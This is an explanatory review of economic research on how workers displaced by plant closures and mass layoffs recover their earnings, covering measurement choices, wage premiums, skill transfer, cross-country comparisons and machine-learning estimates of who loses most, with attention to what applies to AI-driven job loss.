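# What predicted recovery for workers displaced by past economic shocks, and what carries over to AI

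## Who counts as displaced, and how recovery is measured

Job displacement is the loss of a job because an employer closes, moves or cuts staff, not because of anything the worker did or chose. Since the early 1990s, economists have used tax, social security and unemployment insurance records to track displaced workers' pay, in some cases for twenty years. Some of these workers soon earn as much as they would have in the old job, while others never do. Savings, contacts, moving, retraining, age, education and the state of the local economy may all affect who recovers. The question has become more pressing because AI may displace workers in many occupations and places at once. How much of the older research applies to AI depends on whom the researchers counted as displaced and how they defined recovery.

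### Who counts

In the United States, the official definition comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Worker Displacement* (2026), the latest report on a survey run every two years since 1984. The definition covers wage and salary workers aged 20 or over who lost or left a job because the plant or company closed or moved, there was not enough work for them, or the employer abolished their position or shift. It excludes people whose seasonal job ended, whose own business failed, or who lost or left a job for another reason, such as misconduct or a better offer elsewhere. It also excludes graduates who cannot find work, because they have not lost a job, even if the jobs they would have filled have disappeared.

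By this definition, 7.4 million people lost jobs between 2023 and 2025, and 3.3 million of them had worked for their employer for at least three years. Of those 3.3 million, 44 percent lost their job because the employer abolished their position or shift, 33 percent because the plant or company closed or moved, and 23 percent because there was not enough work.

The line between a layoff and a quit is less clear than the definition suggests. A machinist who hears that the plant is in trouble and takes another job a month before it closes has formally quit. In *Reconsidering the Consequences of Worker Displacements*, Flaaen, Shapiro and Sorkin (2019) matched workers' own reasons for leaving with administrative data on their employers. They separated the immediate reason for leaving from the ultimate one, and treated workers as displaced if they would have stayed had the firm not shrunk.

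### Why closures and mass layoffs

An employer that dismisses one worker out of fifty probably chose that worker for a reason, which may also lower the worker's pay in later jobs. When a whole plant closes, good and bad workers alike lose their jobs, so what happens to them afterward is better evidence of the effects of job loss.

Athey, Simon and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Earnings Impact of Job Loss Across Workers, Establishments, and Markets*, studied only job losses from workplace closures. Their data cover about 21,000 closures in Sweden between 1997 and 2014, which displaced some 180,000 workers. They counted a workplace as closed if it disappeared from the records or lost at least 90 percent of its staff. They excluded cases in which 30 percent or more of the workers moved to the same new workplace, since a firm that merges or changes its name can look like a closure.

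But closures account for only a third of displacement among longer-serving American workers, and the Swedish closures were mostly at small workplaces. Many researchers therefore study mass layoffs, usually defined as a cut of 30 percent or more in an employer's workforce within a short time. The threshold comes from a 1993 study of Pennsylvania workers by Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan, which became the model for most later work.

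In a mass layoff, however, the employer often still chooses who goes. Birinci, Park and See (2025), in *The Heterogeneous Impacts of Job Displacement*, linked Canadian tax data to the legally required forms on which employers state why a job ended. Workers laid off in the months before the main cut had earned less, and ranked lower on their employer's pay scale, than workers laid off after it. They also lost more afterwards. Economists call this problem selection. When laid-off workers already differ from those who keep their jobs, part of the later difference between the two groups would have appeared anyway. Closures reduce selection but do not eliminate it, because some workers leave a failing plant early and those who stay may not be typical.

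The 30 percent threshold also leaves out most job losses. Flaaen and colleagues found that only 28 percent of the departures American workers attributed to trouble at the firm took place during a mass layoff. A company that replaces a few clerks with AI each quarter might never reach the threshold, and most studies would leave out its former clerks.

### Measuring the gap

To measure what a displaced worker lost, researchers need to estimate what that worker would have earned in the old job. Nobody can observe this, so they use a comparison group of similar workers who kept their jobs. Suppose two workers at similar plants each earn $50,000 a year in constant prices, and one plant closes.

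| Year | Matched worker who keeps the job | Displaced worker | Gap | Gap as a share of former earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the closure | $50,000 | $50,000 | $0 | 0% |
| 1 | $51,000 | $36,000 | $15,000 | 30% |
| 5 | $55,000 | $47,000 | $8,000 | 16% |
| 10 | $60,000 | $54,000 | $6,000 | 12% |

The gap is the earnings loss, and recovery means the closing of that gap. Suppose the gap is $15,000 in year 1, $12,000 in year 2, $8,000 in each of years 3 to 5 and $6,000 in each of years 6 to 10. The total loss is $81,000, or about 1.6 years of former earnings. Economists usually discount later losses because a dollar in ten years is worth less than a dollar now. Davis and von Wachter, in *Recessions and the Cost of Job Loss* (2011), discounted losses over the twenty years after the layoff at 5 percent a year. At that rate, the ten-year total here would be about 1.3 years of former earnings.

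The displaced worker in the example has a job again within the first year and is back at $50,000 in year 6. Neither counts as recovery, because the matched worker earns $56,000 by year 6 and the gap stays at $6,000 from then on. Inflation can hide more of the loss. If prices rise by 2 percent a year, a worker who gets back to the old $50,000 on the payslip after six years can buy only what about $44,400 bought before.

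The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that in January 2026, 66 percent of the longer-serving workers displaced in the previous three years had jobs. Among those who had moved from one full-time job to another and reported their pay, about 49 percent earned at least as much as before. The Bureau compares their pay with their own past pay, not with that of a comparison group, so some of the 49 percent, like the worker in year 6, still earn less than they would have if they had not been displaced.

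An event study makes the same comparison for thousands of workers. Researchers line up everyone's earnings by time since the layoff, whatever the calendar year, and estimate an equation of this kind, here in the form that Flaaen and colleagues use:

e(i,t) = α(i) + γ(t) + βX(i,t) + Σ δ(k)·D(k,i,t) + u(i,t)

Here e is what worker i earned in quarter t. The term α accounts for the worker's usual pay, γ for whatever happened to everyone in that quarter, and X for age. D equals 1 if the worker lost the job exactly k quarters earlier and 0 otherwise, and u is what remains unexplained. The coefficients of interest, δ(k), give the average earnings gap in each quarter from three before the layoff to sixteen after it.

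All this assumes that, without the layoff, the two groups' earnings would have moved in parallel. Researchers can partly test this by checking whether the gap was close to zero well before the layoff. They also choose the comparison group carefully. For example, Athey and colleagues match each displaced worker to three comparison workers on a long list of worker, workplace and area traits.

The average loss can still be far from the usual one. *Adjusters and Casualties* (Hanushek, Janssen and colleagues, 2025) compares each worker who lost a job when a German firm closed between 2000 and 2005 with a weighted blend of twenty similar workers. These were the workers of the same gender, education, industry and occupation with the closest earnings history, weighted so that the blend tracked the displaced worker's pay over the years before the closure. The most common loss over the next five years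 was only about three months' former pay, and nearly a quarter of the displaced workers out-earned their comparison. A minority with catastrophic losses accounted for most of the average. The researchers acknowledge that the estimate for any one person is noisy, and they rely on the shape of the whole distribution.

### Choices that change the estimate

The measured loss depends heavily on how researchers treat people with no earnings. Suppose that nine out of ten displaced workers follow the path in the table and the tenth never works again. In year 5 the nine average $47,000 and the gap is $8,000. With the tenth included, the average falls to $42,300 and the gap grows to $12,700. Many researchers have dropped people with long stretches of zero earnings because administrative records rarely show whether such a person is looking for work, has retired or has moved abroad. Flaaen and colleagues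 had survey answers that let them tell. When they counted the zeros of people still looking for work, the lasting losses roughly doubled. Counting every zero can overstate losses, however. Hanushek and colleagues, for example, count people who went into self-employment or government jobs as earning nothing.

Only people with jobs have wages, so studies of hourly or daily wages leave out many of the worst-hit workers, and the displaced workers who remain no longer match the comparison group. A year after the Swedish closures, 13 percent of displaced workers had no earnings, compared with 3 percent of the comparison group. Athey and colleagues therefore use annual earnings, including zeros.

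Researchers also require workers to have held the lost job for a minimum time. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1993) required six years, as do Birinci and colleagues, while Athey and colleagues require three and Flaaen and colleagues one. Workers who have been in a job longer tend to have more to lose, and Flaaen and colleagues suspect that their shorter requirement explains why they find smaller long-run losses than Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan did. A three-year rule would exclude more than half of the Americans displaced between 2023 and 2025.

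The choice of comparison group can determine whether displaced workers seem to recover. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan defined the loss as the effect of displacement "rather than being able to keep his or her job indefinitely", and compared displaced workers with people who stayed continuously employed. Krolikowski (2017), in *Choosing a Control Group for Displaced Workers*, argues that this comparison overstates the loss. *Measuring the True Impact of Job Loss on Future Earnings* (2017), a short account of the same work from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, shows why with a simulation. Every worker earns 10 per period and has a 15 percent chance each period of losing the job. Those who lose it go one period without pay and then start again at the same wage, so job loss does no lasting harm. Yet compared with people who never lose a job, displaced workers seem to earn 1.5 less per period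 permanently, because they still face the 15 percent risk and the comparison group, by construction, faces none. The false loss disappears if the comparison group is everyone who kept a job in the period when the displaced workers lost theirs.

In American survey data, both methods show an initial drop of about 30 percent. Ten years on, Krolikowski estimates a loss of around 25 percent compared with workers who were never displaced, but under 5 percent compared with workers who kept their job that year. The lower figure is also biased, because one layoff often makes another more likely, and those later layoffs are part of the harm from the first. Adjusting for this still leaves the ten-year loss under 10 percent. The comparison with never-displaced workers measures the value of a guarantee against ever losing a job, while the other measures the value of preventing a single layoff.

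Both methods need a comparison group that the shock has left largely unaffected. If AI held down pay across a whole occupation, the people who kept their jobs would earn less too. The gap between them and displaced workers would narrow, and researchers could mistake a general fall in pay for recovery.

Administrative records cover millions of people and measure pay well, but usually lack the reason for leaving. Surveys have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Among workers who left during a mass layoff, 55 percent told interviewers that they left because of trouble at the firm, but Flaaen and colleagues estimate that the firm's contraction caused about 85 percent of the departures, and that the records alone give nearly the right earnings loss. In Canada, however, Birinci and colleagues found that about 44 percent of apparent mass-layoff departures had no separation form and were mostly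 reorganisations in which nobody lost a job. The earnings loss was 28 percent across all the apparent departures, 54 percent for people whom the employer had actually laid off, and 22 percent for people who quit. The two teams differ partly over whom to count. People who left early belong in an estimate of how a shrinking employer affects its workforce, but including them lowers the estimated effect of a layoff on the person laid off.

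Surveys record why people lost their jobs, but they depend on memory. The Bureau's survey covers the past three years, and what people recall of a job loss may depend on what happened afterwards. In *Estimating the "True" Cost of Job Loss*, von Wachter, Handwerker and Hildreth (2009) linked the survey to Californian wage records. When they used similar methods on both sources and allowed for errors in reported wages, the two gave similar estimates of losses, which were larger than those from the survey alone.

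### Predictors and causes

If displaced workers with $10,000 in savings recover faster than those with none, the money may be the cause, because it covers the rent while they turn down a bad offer and wait for a better one. But people who have saved $10,000 also tend to have had steadier jobs, better health or a partner with an income, and any of these could speed recovery by itself. Savings would predict recovery in either case, but a $10,000 cheque would help a worker without savings only if the money itself speeds recovery.

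A comparison group does not show whether a trait that predicts recovery also causes it. An event study can estimate the effect of job loss on people with savings and on people without. Even if both estimates are sound, the difference between them does not isolate the effect of savings, because the two groups differ in other ways. Similarly, older workers lose more, but they also tend to have longer service, skills tied to one employer and stronger reasons not to move. Athey and colleagues caution that one observable trait can stand in for several mechanisms. A government can use predictors alone to find the people most in need, but it needs to know the causes to choose what help to give them.

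The evidence on recovery comes in several forms, and they do not all bear on causes equally well:

- Event studies of closures and mass layoffs estimate what the loss of a job did to earnings. When researchers split the results by age, education or place, they learn who lost more, but not why.
- Statistical models combine many traits into a predicted loss, the average earnings loss expected for workers with given characteristics. They can help direct aid to the right people without identifying which aid works.
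- Comparisons between places, such as US commuting zones (groups of counties that form one local labour market) with more or less competition from imports, take in people who never held the lost jobs. People move in and out, however, so a town's recovery and its former workers' recovery can differ.
- Natural experiments use a rule or accident that gives similar people different treatment. If a law grants severance pay after three years' service, workers just over the line and just under it differ in little but the money. The answer holds most securely for people near the line.
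- Randomised trials, which researchers have run on retraining, give the firmest evidence of cause. Most are too small to reveal whether the trainees took jobs that other applicants would have had.
- Measures of AI exposure estimate the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. They are not forecasts of job loss, and say nothing by themselves about how anyone would fare after it.

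## Earnings in the years after a mass layoff

Event studies of mass layoffs in several places and decades have found much the same pattern. Workers' earnings drop sharply when the job ends, partly recover over the next few years, and then stay well below the comparison group's for as long as the records run. Economists largely agree on this pattern but disagree about why earnings do not fully recover, and the reason affects what kind of help could close the remaining gap.

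### Size and duration of the loss

The best-known estimate comes from Pennsylvania in the early 1980s, when the steel industry was shrinking. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1992 working paper, published as an article in 1993) uses quarterly pay records for 5 percent of the state's employees from 1974 to 1986 to follow long-serving workers who left their firms from 1980 onward. The median worker in this group had earned about $23,000 a year in 1987 dollars. Six years after a mass layoff, displaced workers earned $1,500 a quarter less than expected, a loss of 25 percent of their former pay, and the gap had hardly narrowed since the third year.

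Earnings began to slip about three years before the layoff, as temporary layoffs became more common. By the last quarter in the old job, they were about $1,000 below the expected level. Using only the last year of pay before the layoff as the baseline would have made the estimated loss nearly 50 percent smaller, because pay had already fallen. People who kept their jobs at the shrinking firms also fell behind. After five years, displaced workers' losses were $1,200 a quarter measured against these colleagues and $1,500 measured against long-serving workers across the state.

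Losses were about as large outside manufacturing as within it, but they varied widely by industry. After five years, workers from steel and other primary metals were losing about $11,200 a year, and those from finance and services about $2,530. The depressed area around Pittsburgh accounted for only part of the average loss. Jacobson and colleagues estimated that if the whole state's labour market had been as strong as Philadelphia's, the long-term loss would still have been about 70 percent as large. In the published version, Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1993) also reported that losses depended only slightly on age and sex.

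The 25 percent figure covers only people who had some pay in Pennsylvania in every calendar year. About a fifth of the long-serving workers who left a firm never appeared in the state's pay records again.

Other economists have since repeated the study in places with a different mix of industries. Manufacturing accounted for 75 percent of the displaced workers in Pennsylvania, but only 16 percent in Connecticut around the 2001 recession, which Couch and Placzek (2010) studied in *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers Revisited*. Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury (2020), in *Sources of Displaced Workers' Long-Term Earnings Losses*, followed people in Washington State who lost a job between 2008 and 2010 that they had held for at least six years. Schmieder, von Wachter and Heining (2023), in *The Costs of Job Displacement over the Business Cycle and Its Sources*, used three decades of social security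 records on men aged 24 to 50 who had worked for at least three years at a West German workplace with 50 or more staff.

| Study | Where and when | Loss at first | Loss later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobson and colleagues | Pennsylvania, 1980–1986 | 40% | 25% after six years |
| Couch and Placzek | Connecticut, around 2001 | 33% | 15% after six years |
| Lachowska and colleagues | Washington State, 2008–2010 | 49% | 16% after five years |
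| Schmieder and colleagues | West Germany, 1980–1994 | just under 30% | 15% after ten years |

The rows are not quite comparable. The Washington figures cover only workers who claimed unemployment benefit at some time between 2002 and 2014, so everyone in the comparison group had been through at least one temporary layoff. When Lachowska and colleagues added people who never claimed, the loss after five years rose from 16 to 23 percent. In Connecticut, claimants were still 32 percent behind after six years, against 15 percent for all displaced workers. Pennsylvania had an unusually high proportion of claimants, which helps explain its larger average loss. People claim because they have not found a job quickly, and claiming does not itself lower their later pay.

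Krolikowski's objection to comparing displaced workers with people who never lose a job applies to the American rows. In Washington, the comparison workers had to stay with the same employer until the end of 2014. The German comparison workers could lose their jobs later, yet the earnings gap was still about 15 percent after ten years and had not closed after fifteen. But Schmieder and colleagues counted everyone who dropped out of the records as earning nothing, which probably overstates the German gap somewhat.

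Washington is one of the few American states where employers report hours as well as pay, so Lachowska and colleagues could separate the effect of fewer hours from that of lower hourly pay. In the quarter after the layoff, lost hours accounted for about three quarters of lost earnings. Five years later, hours had nearly recovered, and lower hourly pay accounted for about 70 percent of the loss. Hourly pay had fallen by about 12 percent at the time of the layoff and had barely risen since, relative to the comparison group. If the workers' losses continued at the same level for twenty years, they would total about 2.5 years of former pay, discounted at 5 percent a year.

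Some displaced workers also died earlier. *Job Displacement and Mortality* (Sullivan and von Wachter, 2009) matched the earnings records of Pennsylvanian men to national Social Security death records from 1980 to 2006, which included deaths of men who had left the state. Among long-serving men, death rates in the year after displacement were 50 to 100 percent higher than expected. The increase shrank quickly, but twenty years later the annual risk of death was still 10 to 15 percent higher. If an increase of that size lasted for life, a man displaced at 40 would lose 12 to 18 months of life expectancy.

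Sullivan and von Wachter tested whether firms had picked less healthy men for layoff and concluded that this did not explain the rise in mortality. They also found that mortality rose more among men whose earnings fell more. That does not prove that the lost money harmed them, since an illness that follows a layoff can both cut a man's earnings and shorten his life.

### Lost premiums and lost matches

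Suppose a machinist earned $30 an hour at a plant that closed and now earns $26 somewhere else. The plant may have paid all its staff more than other employers would, in which case the machinist has lost a firm wage premium. Or the machinist may have been what economists call a good match for that plant, worth more there than anywhere else, perhaps after years of learning to run one difficult press. Or the new job may be driving a van, which doesn't use machining skills.

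To tell premiums apart from the rest, economists use a model that John Abowd, Francis Kramarz and David Margolis introduced in 1999:

log wage(i,t) = α(i) + ψ(j) + θ(t) + u(i,t)

Here α is what worker i tends to earn anywhere, ψ is the premium that employer j pays to everyone, θ captures changes common to all workers in year t, and u is the remainder. People who change jobs make it possible to estimate ψ. If workers usually lose 10 percent when they move from firm A to firm B and gain 10 percent when they move from B to A, then A pays a premium of about 10 percent over B.

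Lachowska and colleagues split the fall in displaced workers' hourly wages into three parts:

change in log wage = change in premium + change in match + direct effect

The match is measured as the part of a worker's pay in a particular job that neither the worker's usual pay nor the employer's premium explains, averaged over the whole time in that job. The direct effect is the rest of the wage loss, from causes such as lost seniority or employers' suspicion of people who have been laid off. Five years after the layoff, hourly wages were 11.5 log points lower (for small changes, a log point is close to 1 percent). Lost premiums accounted for 2.0 points, or 17 percent of the loss, lost matches for 6.5 points and the direct effect for the remaining 3.0.

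Premiums account for so little because 70 percent of the displaced workers moved to an employer in the same or a higher fifth of the premium ranking. These workers still took large pay cuts. The 30 percent who moved to a lower fifth lost an average of 29 log points in wages, nearly 19 of them from lost premiums.

Lachowska and colleagues suggest that a job lasting six years or more usually lasted because it was an unusually good match, and that finding another as good takes a long time. But this measure of a match partly reflects anything that kept one person's pay at one employer above the usual level. The worker may have been more productive there, or the employer may have had a pay policy that favoured that worker for other reasons. We cannot tell which from the numbers alone.

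How much society loses depends on why the workers' earnings fell. Robert Hall, an economist commenting on Davis and von Wachter's work, pointed out that if a firm pays people more than their work is worth, and they then do equally productive work elsewhere at normal wages, their earnings fall but the economy produces just as much. If the layoff has broken up a productive match between worker and firm, the economy loses output as well.

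Schmieder and colleagues estimated the same kind of premium for German employers and found nearly the opposite, that lost premiums accounted for roughly 75 percent of displaced workers' wage losses. The average premium fell by about 6 log points at the layoff and barely recovered in fifteen years. Workers from the lowest-paying fifth of the employers that laid off staff lost no premium, and their wages eventually caught up with the comparison group's. Workers from the highest-paying fifth lost more than 10 log points of premium, and their wages stayed down.

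The two estimates differ partly because displaced Germans came disproportionately from high-premium employers, so more of them had a large premium to lose. When Schmieder and colleagues applied Washington's pattern of moves between high- and low-premium employers to the German workers, the German share of the loss due to premiums fell from about 75 to about 50 percent. When they applied the German pattern to the Washington workers, the Washington share rose from about 15 to a little over 30 percent. Differences in the employers that workers left and joined therefore account for less than half of the gap between the two estimates.

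The rest is harder to explain. In Washington, even workers from low-premium employers suffered large wage losses, although they had little premium to lose. Lachowska and colleagues speculate that formal occupational training makes German workers' skills easier for a new employer to recognise and use, so a match with a particular employer is worth less. Schmieder and colleagues wonder whether the depth of the 2008 recession made Washington a special case.

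Evidence from Ohio counts against the recession as the main reason. In *The Firm's Role in Displaced Workers' Earnings Losses*, Moore and Scott-Clayton (2025) studied workers displaced there between 2002 and 2008, mostly before the worst of that recession. The workers' long-run earnings loss was 22 percent, and lost premiums accounted for a quarter of it. In the 2019 version of the paper, the share stayed between 16 and 24 percent across different samples and definitions of displacement. These are shares of lost earnings, since Ohio does not record hours. The equivalent share in Washington was only 9 percent, but in both states premiums explain far less of the loss than in Germany.

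For workers laid off from Ohio's manufacturers, however, premiums explained half of the loss. This fits the German evidence that people lose the most in premiums when they leave employers that paid generously. The share of the loss explained by premiums therefore probably varies by industry, even within one state.

Earnings losses also vary with how long people go without work. Fallick, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2025), in *Job Displacement and Earnings Losses*, found that displaced workers with little or no time between jobs lost nothing on average, while those with long jobless spells had large and persistent losses and tended to end up at lower-paying firms. In Germany, men who moved straight into a new job earned about 5 percent less at first and then largely caught up. Men who were out of work for a long time lost far more, in large part because they joined employers that pay similar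 workers less.

Workers whom other employers want will find jobs quickly and be paid well in them, even if time out of work does no harm in itself, so we can't conclude that speed alone protects people. But Schmieder and colleagues cite their earlier causal estimates that longer spells out of work lower the next wage, so part of the link between speed and pay is probably causal. This doesn't explain the Ohio and Washington results, since most displaced workers in Washington had a job within two years at an employer that paid as well as their old one.

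### Skills that do not transfer

In the Pennsylvania records, displaced manufacturing workers who had found another job in the same narrow industry were earning 20 percent less than expected six years after the layoff. Those who had moved to a different manufacturing industry were earning 18 percent less, so knowledge of one narrow industry seems to have been worth little. Workers who had left manufacturing were earning 38 percent less. Either their skills were less useful outside factories, or factories paid more regardless of skill.

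A worker's industry is a crude guide to their skills, because a bookkeeper at a steelworks and a bookkeeper at a hospital do much the same work. In *How General Is Human Capital?*, Gathmann and Schönberg (2010) compared German occupations by the tasks people do in them. By this measure, a baker is closer to a cook than to a bank clerk. Gathmann and Schönberg found that workers mostly move to occupations with similar tasks, and that task-specific skills accounted for up to 52 percent of individual wage growth over a career. Workers can therefore carry much of what they have learned into a new job that uses it. The evidence covers people who change jobs for any reason, many by choice, so it describes how skills carry over but does not measure what workers lose in a layoff.

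*Understanding the Scarring Effect of Recessions* (Huckfeldt, 2022) found that US job losers' earnings losses were concentrated among those who went back to work in a lower-skilled occupation, which job losers are more likely to do in recessions. Moving to a lower-skilled occupation seems to matter more than changing occupation in itself.

*Skill Mismatch and the Costs of Job Displacement* (Neffke, Nedelkoska and Wiederhold, 2024) looked more closely at the direction of job moves, comparing the work histories of Germans whose workplaces closed between 1975 and 2010 with those of similar workers who were not displaced. Closures made workers about eleven times as likely to change occupation. The study distinguished new jobs that required skills the worker did not yet have, as when a bookkeeper becomes a financial controller, from new jobs that left existing skills unused, as when a bookkeeper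 becomes a cashier. Workers who moved to more demanding jobs caught up with their comparison group's earnings within about seven years, while those who moved to less demanding jobs had permanently lower earnings.

Skill transferability is one of the more useful predictors of recovery, but it is less clear how much of the recovery it causes. Employers filling demanding jobs tend to choose people who interview well, learn quickly or come with a recommendation, and such people might have recovered in any job. Neffke and colleagues attribute the difference in recovery to the jobs rather than the workers, and their matching on work histories supports this. But matching cannot account for qualities that never appear in a work history, so placing any displaced bookkeeper in a controller's job might not bring the same recovery.

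Changing occupation is not harmful in itself. Hanushek and colleagues found that German workers with very small earnings losses had switched industry, occupation and especially region soon after the closure. Comparable workers with catastrophic losses switched about as often in the long run, but took longer to do so.

The skill explanation also overlaps with the premium explanation. A welder who takes a warehouse job no longer uses the welding skill, and the warehouse may also pay everyone less. In the German data, workers who changed industry or occupation lost more, but much of the extra loss disappeared once Schmieder and colleagues accounted for the fall in the employer's premium. Adding one study's share for premiums to another's share for skills would therefore be wrong. An economist who leaves out premiums may attribute to lost skill a loss that came from a fall in the employer's premium.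 The reverse mistake is also possible, because employers that pay high premiums may also be the ones that make the most use of skilled work.

This overlap makes it harder to decide what help to offer, because training can replace a lost skill, but workers can recover a lost pay premium only by getting a job at another firm that pays one. These studies also all look at skills whose value elsewhere was fairly stable, which may not be the case when technology changes the work within the occupation itself.

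### Differences between countries

Schmieder and colleagues designed their German sample to resemble the American ones and found losses of similar size. Many economists had expected a difference, because American workers change jobs more often and American firms create more new jobs, which might have sped up recovery, while Germany has a stronger safety net. Even in Germany, unemployment insurance replaced only about a quarter of displaced workers' lost earnings, because it pays nothing to people who have returned to work at a lower wage.

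*The Unequal Consequences of Job Loss across Countries* (Bertheau, Acabbi and colleagues, 2023) applied one research design to linked records of workers and employers from seven European countries, so that differences in definitions would not be mistaken for differences in outcomes. Displaced workers in Denmark and Sweden had the smallest earnings losses. Those in Italy, Spain and Portugal lost about three times as much, and losses in Austria and France were in between.

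The low-loss and high-loss countries differed mainly in how many displaced workers found a job at all, and far fewer did in southern Europe. Lost premiums explained a substantial part of the fall in wages in all seven countries, which suggests that the German result is closer to the European norm than the Washington one is. But if the larger problem in Spain is that displaced workers don't find jobs, lower wages among those who do cannot explain most of the gap in losses between Spain and Sweden.

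Denmark and Sweden spend heavily on retraining and job-search help, but the comparison cannot prove that this spending explains their workers' better outcomes. It provides only seven national averages, and the countries differ in many other ways that could affect how easily people find jobs, including general unemployment, hiring rules, early retirement and firm size. Using the same research design everywhere does not remove those differences. The workers who lose their jobs may also differ between countries, because dismissal rules influence whom an employer can let go.

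Administrative records may also overstate losses most in southern Europe, where more people are self-employed or work off the books. A natural experiment within one country would be much better evidence of a policy's effects.

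## Which workers recovered and how well it could be predicted

The workers who lose the most from a layoff tend to differ from the rest in several ways. A 56-year-old press operator in a small town probably left school early, stayed with one employer for many years and learned a trade that few other local firms need. Comparing one trait at a time cannot separate the effect of age from that of schooling, job or town, so recent studies of Sweden, Austria and Germany analyze many traits together. In these studies, losses differ widely between groups of workers, and even more between workers who look almost identical in the records.

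### How a causal forest finds groups with different losses

*Understanding the Heterogeneity of Earnings Losses After Job Displacement* (Gulyas and Pytka, 2019) studied Austrian workers using a causal forest, a machine-learning method that searches for groups of people whom the same event affected differently. A forest consists of many trees, each of which sorts workers by a series of yes-or-no questions. Athey and colleagues used the same method on the Swedish closures.

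To choose the first question, the algorithm tries every way of dividing the workers in two by a single trait, such as under or over 40, and estimates the earnings loss on each side. In the Austrian version it keeps the split with the highest value of

(τ(L) − τ(R))² · n(L)·n(R) / N²

where τ(L) and τ(R) are the average losses on the two sides, n(L) and n(R) are the numbers of observations and N is their sum. The first part of the formula favours splits that separate large losses from small ones, and the second favours splits into groups of similar size.

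Gulyas and Pytka publish one such tree for 59,144 Austrians who lost jobs in mass layoffs between 1989 and 2009. These workers earned about €6,400 a year less than their comparison group over the following eleven years. The tree first splits them by their former employer's wage premium. Workers from higher-premium firms, about 53.5 percent of the total, lost roughly €8,300 a year, and the others lost €3,900. The €4,400 difference gives this split a score of 4,400² × 0.535 × 0.465, or about 4.8 million. A split that separated 5 percent of workers, with losses €6,000 larger than everyone else's, would score 1.7 million.

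The algorithm then repeats the search within each group. Among workers from lower-premium firms, it split next on how much the worker tended to earn at any employer. Those with lower usual pay lost about €2,600 a year, and those with higher usual pay lost about €7,200. The finished tree had 27 groups.

A single tree is unreliable. If three unlucky 42-year-olds happen to land in the same small group, the tree will show 42 as a dangerous age. The Swedish study guards against this as follows:

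1. Set aside a fifth of the closed workplaces for a final test, and divide the rest into five equal parts. Keep all the workers from one workplace in the same part.
2. Leave one part out. From the other four, draw a random half of the data, use some of it to choose the splits and the remainder to estimate the losses. A worker whose bad luck helped to create a group then does not add to that group's estimated loss.
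3. Grow 2,000 trees in this way, each from a new random draw and with only a random selection of traits available at each split. Combine them, so that patterns that appear in only a few trees count for little.
4. Use the forest to predict losses for the workers in the part left out. Do this for each of the five parts in turn, so that no one's prediction draws on their own workplace's closure.
5. Rank the workers by predicted loss, divide them into tenths, and measure how far each tenth's earnings fell behind its own comparison group's.

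The last step matters because the forest ranked the tenths correctly but underestimated the differences between them.

Swedish workers' earnings fell by 24 percent on average in the first year after a closure. The tenth of workers with the largest predicted losses lost 46 percent, and the tenth with the smallest lost 6 percent. Over seven years, the worst-hit tenth lost 1.98 years of former earnings and the least affected tenth lost 0.36 years. The same ranking worked for closures in 2015 and 2016, after the period Athey and colleagues used to train their forest model.

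Workers in the worst-hit tenth had earned less than the median before the closure, and most of their loss came from not working at all. In the middle of the ranking, more people moved from well-paid jobs to badly paid ones. The gap between the extremes narrowed with time, but much of the apparent recovery in the worst-hit tenth came from falling earnings in its comparison group. Workers in the worst-hit tenth were often older, and their earnings would have declined even without a closure.

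### Age, schooling and place

Of the traits measured, age and schooling differed most between the Swedish workers with the largest predicted losses and those with the smallest. The quarter with the largest predicted losses averaged 51 years of age and 10.1 years of schooling, compared with 36 and 12.6 in the quarter with the smallest. Older workers lost more than younger workers with the same schooling, and workers with less schooling lost more than others of the same age. Young workers with at least a bachelor's degree lost less than 10 percent of their earnings in the first year, while the oldest workers who had not finished upper secondary school lost over 40 percent.

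In Germany, too, displaced workers with less education lost more. Hanushek and colleagues estimate that, over five years, workers lost an average of 1.9 years of earnings if they had no vocational qualification, 1.2 if they had an apprenticeship and 0.8 if they were university graduates. Workers aged 45 or over lost 1.5 years of earnings, compared with 1.1 for those aged 30 or under.

In Austria, age mattered mainly for finding work. With other traits held at the median, the oldest workers in the sample, who were around 50, lost about three times as many days of employment as those under 35. Among people who found jobs, wages fell by about 10 percent for the youngest and 13 percent for the oldest. This may help explain why losses in Pennsylvania depended only slightly on age, since Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan left out people who had stopped working.

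Where people lived also mattered. To separate the effect of place from the effect of workers' traits, Athey and colleagues kept each worker's traits fixed and used the forest to predict their loss under the conditions of every other Swedish local labour market. The quarter of places with the largest predicted losses had about a seventh of the population density of the quarter with the smallest. Their unemployment rate was 10.4 percent, against 6.3 percent, and manufacturing provided 24 percent of their jobs, against 11 percent. Their employment was also concentrated in fewer industries, many of them shrinking.

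They did the same for industries, and the quarter with the largest predicted losses consisted entirely of manufacturing industries. When the researchers combined places and industries, poor conditions did the most harm to workers who were already vulnerable:

| Workers, by their own traits | First-year loss, worst places and industries | First-year loss, best places and industries |
|---|---|---|
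| Most vulnerable quarter | 49% | 23% |
| Most resilient quarter | 14% | 7% |

A resilient worker in a bad market therefore lost less than a vulnerable worker in a good one. But the table compares different people in different places, and workers may have settled where they did for reasons the records do not capture. It does not show that moving to Stockholm would have halved a press operator's loss.

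### The employer they left

In Austria the strongest predictor of earnings losses was the wage premium at the old firm. It accounted for about 70 percent of the importance score, which counts how often and how early the trees split on each trait. Gulyas and Pytka then varied this premium while holding the other traits at the median. A worker from the lowest-paying tenth of firms lost about €1,200 a year, with no fall in wages. A worker from the highest-paying tenth lost almost €8,500 a year, and their wages fell by 16 percent.

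The pattern looks much as it would if workers landed at new firms at random. Someone who leaves one of the best-paying firms will probably move to a worse-paying one, and someone who leaves one of the worst-paying firms will probably move to a better-paying one. Workers from firms with below-median pay premiums did gain some premium when they moved.

Several familiar predictors weakened once the premium was held constant. Workers with longer service lost hardly more than otherwise similar workers with shorter service, although they lost considerably more in a simple comparison. Manufacturing workers lost more only because manufacturers tended to pay higher premiums. The supply of well-paid jobs nearby had a modest effect. Moving the median worker from the region with the worst-paying firms to the region with the best would have reduced the wage loss by 3.6 log points. Regional unemployment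 made almost no difference.

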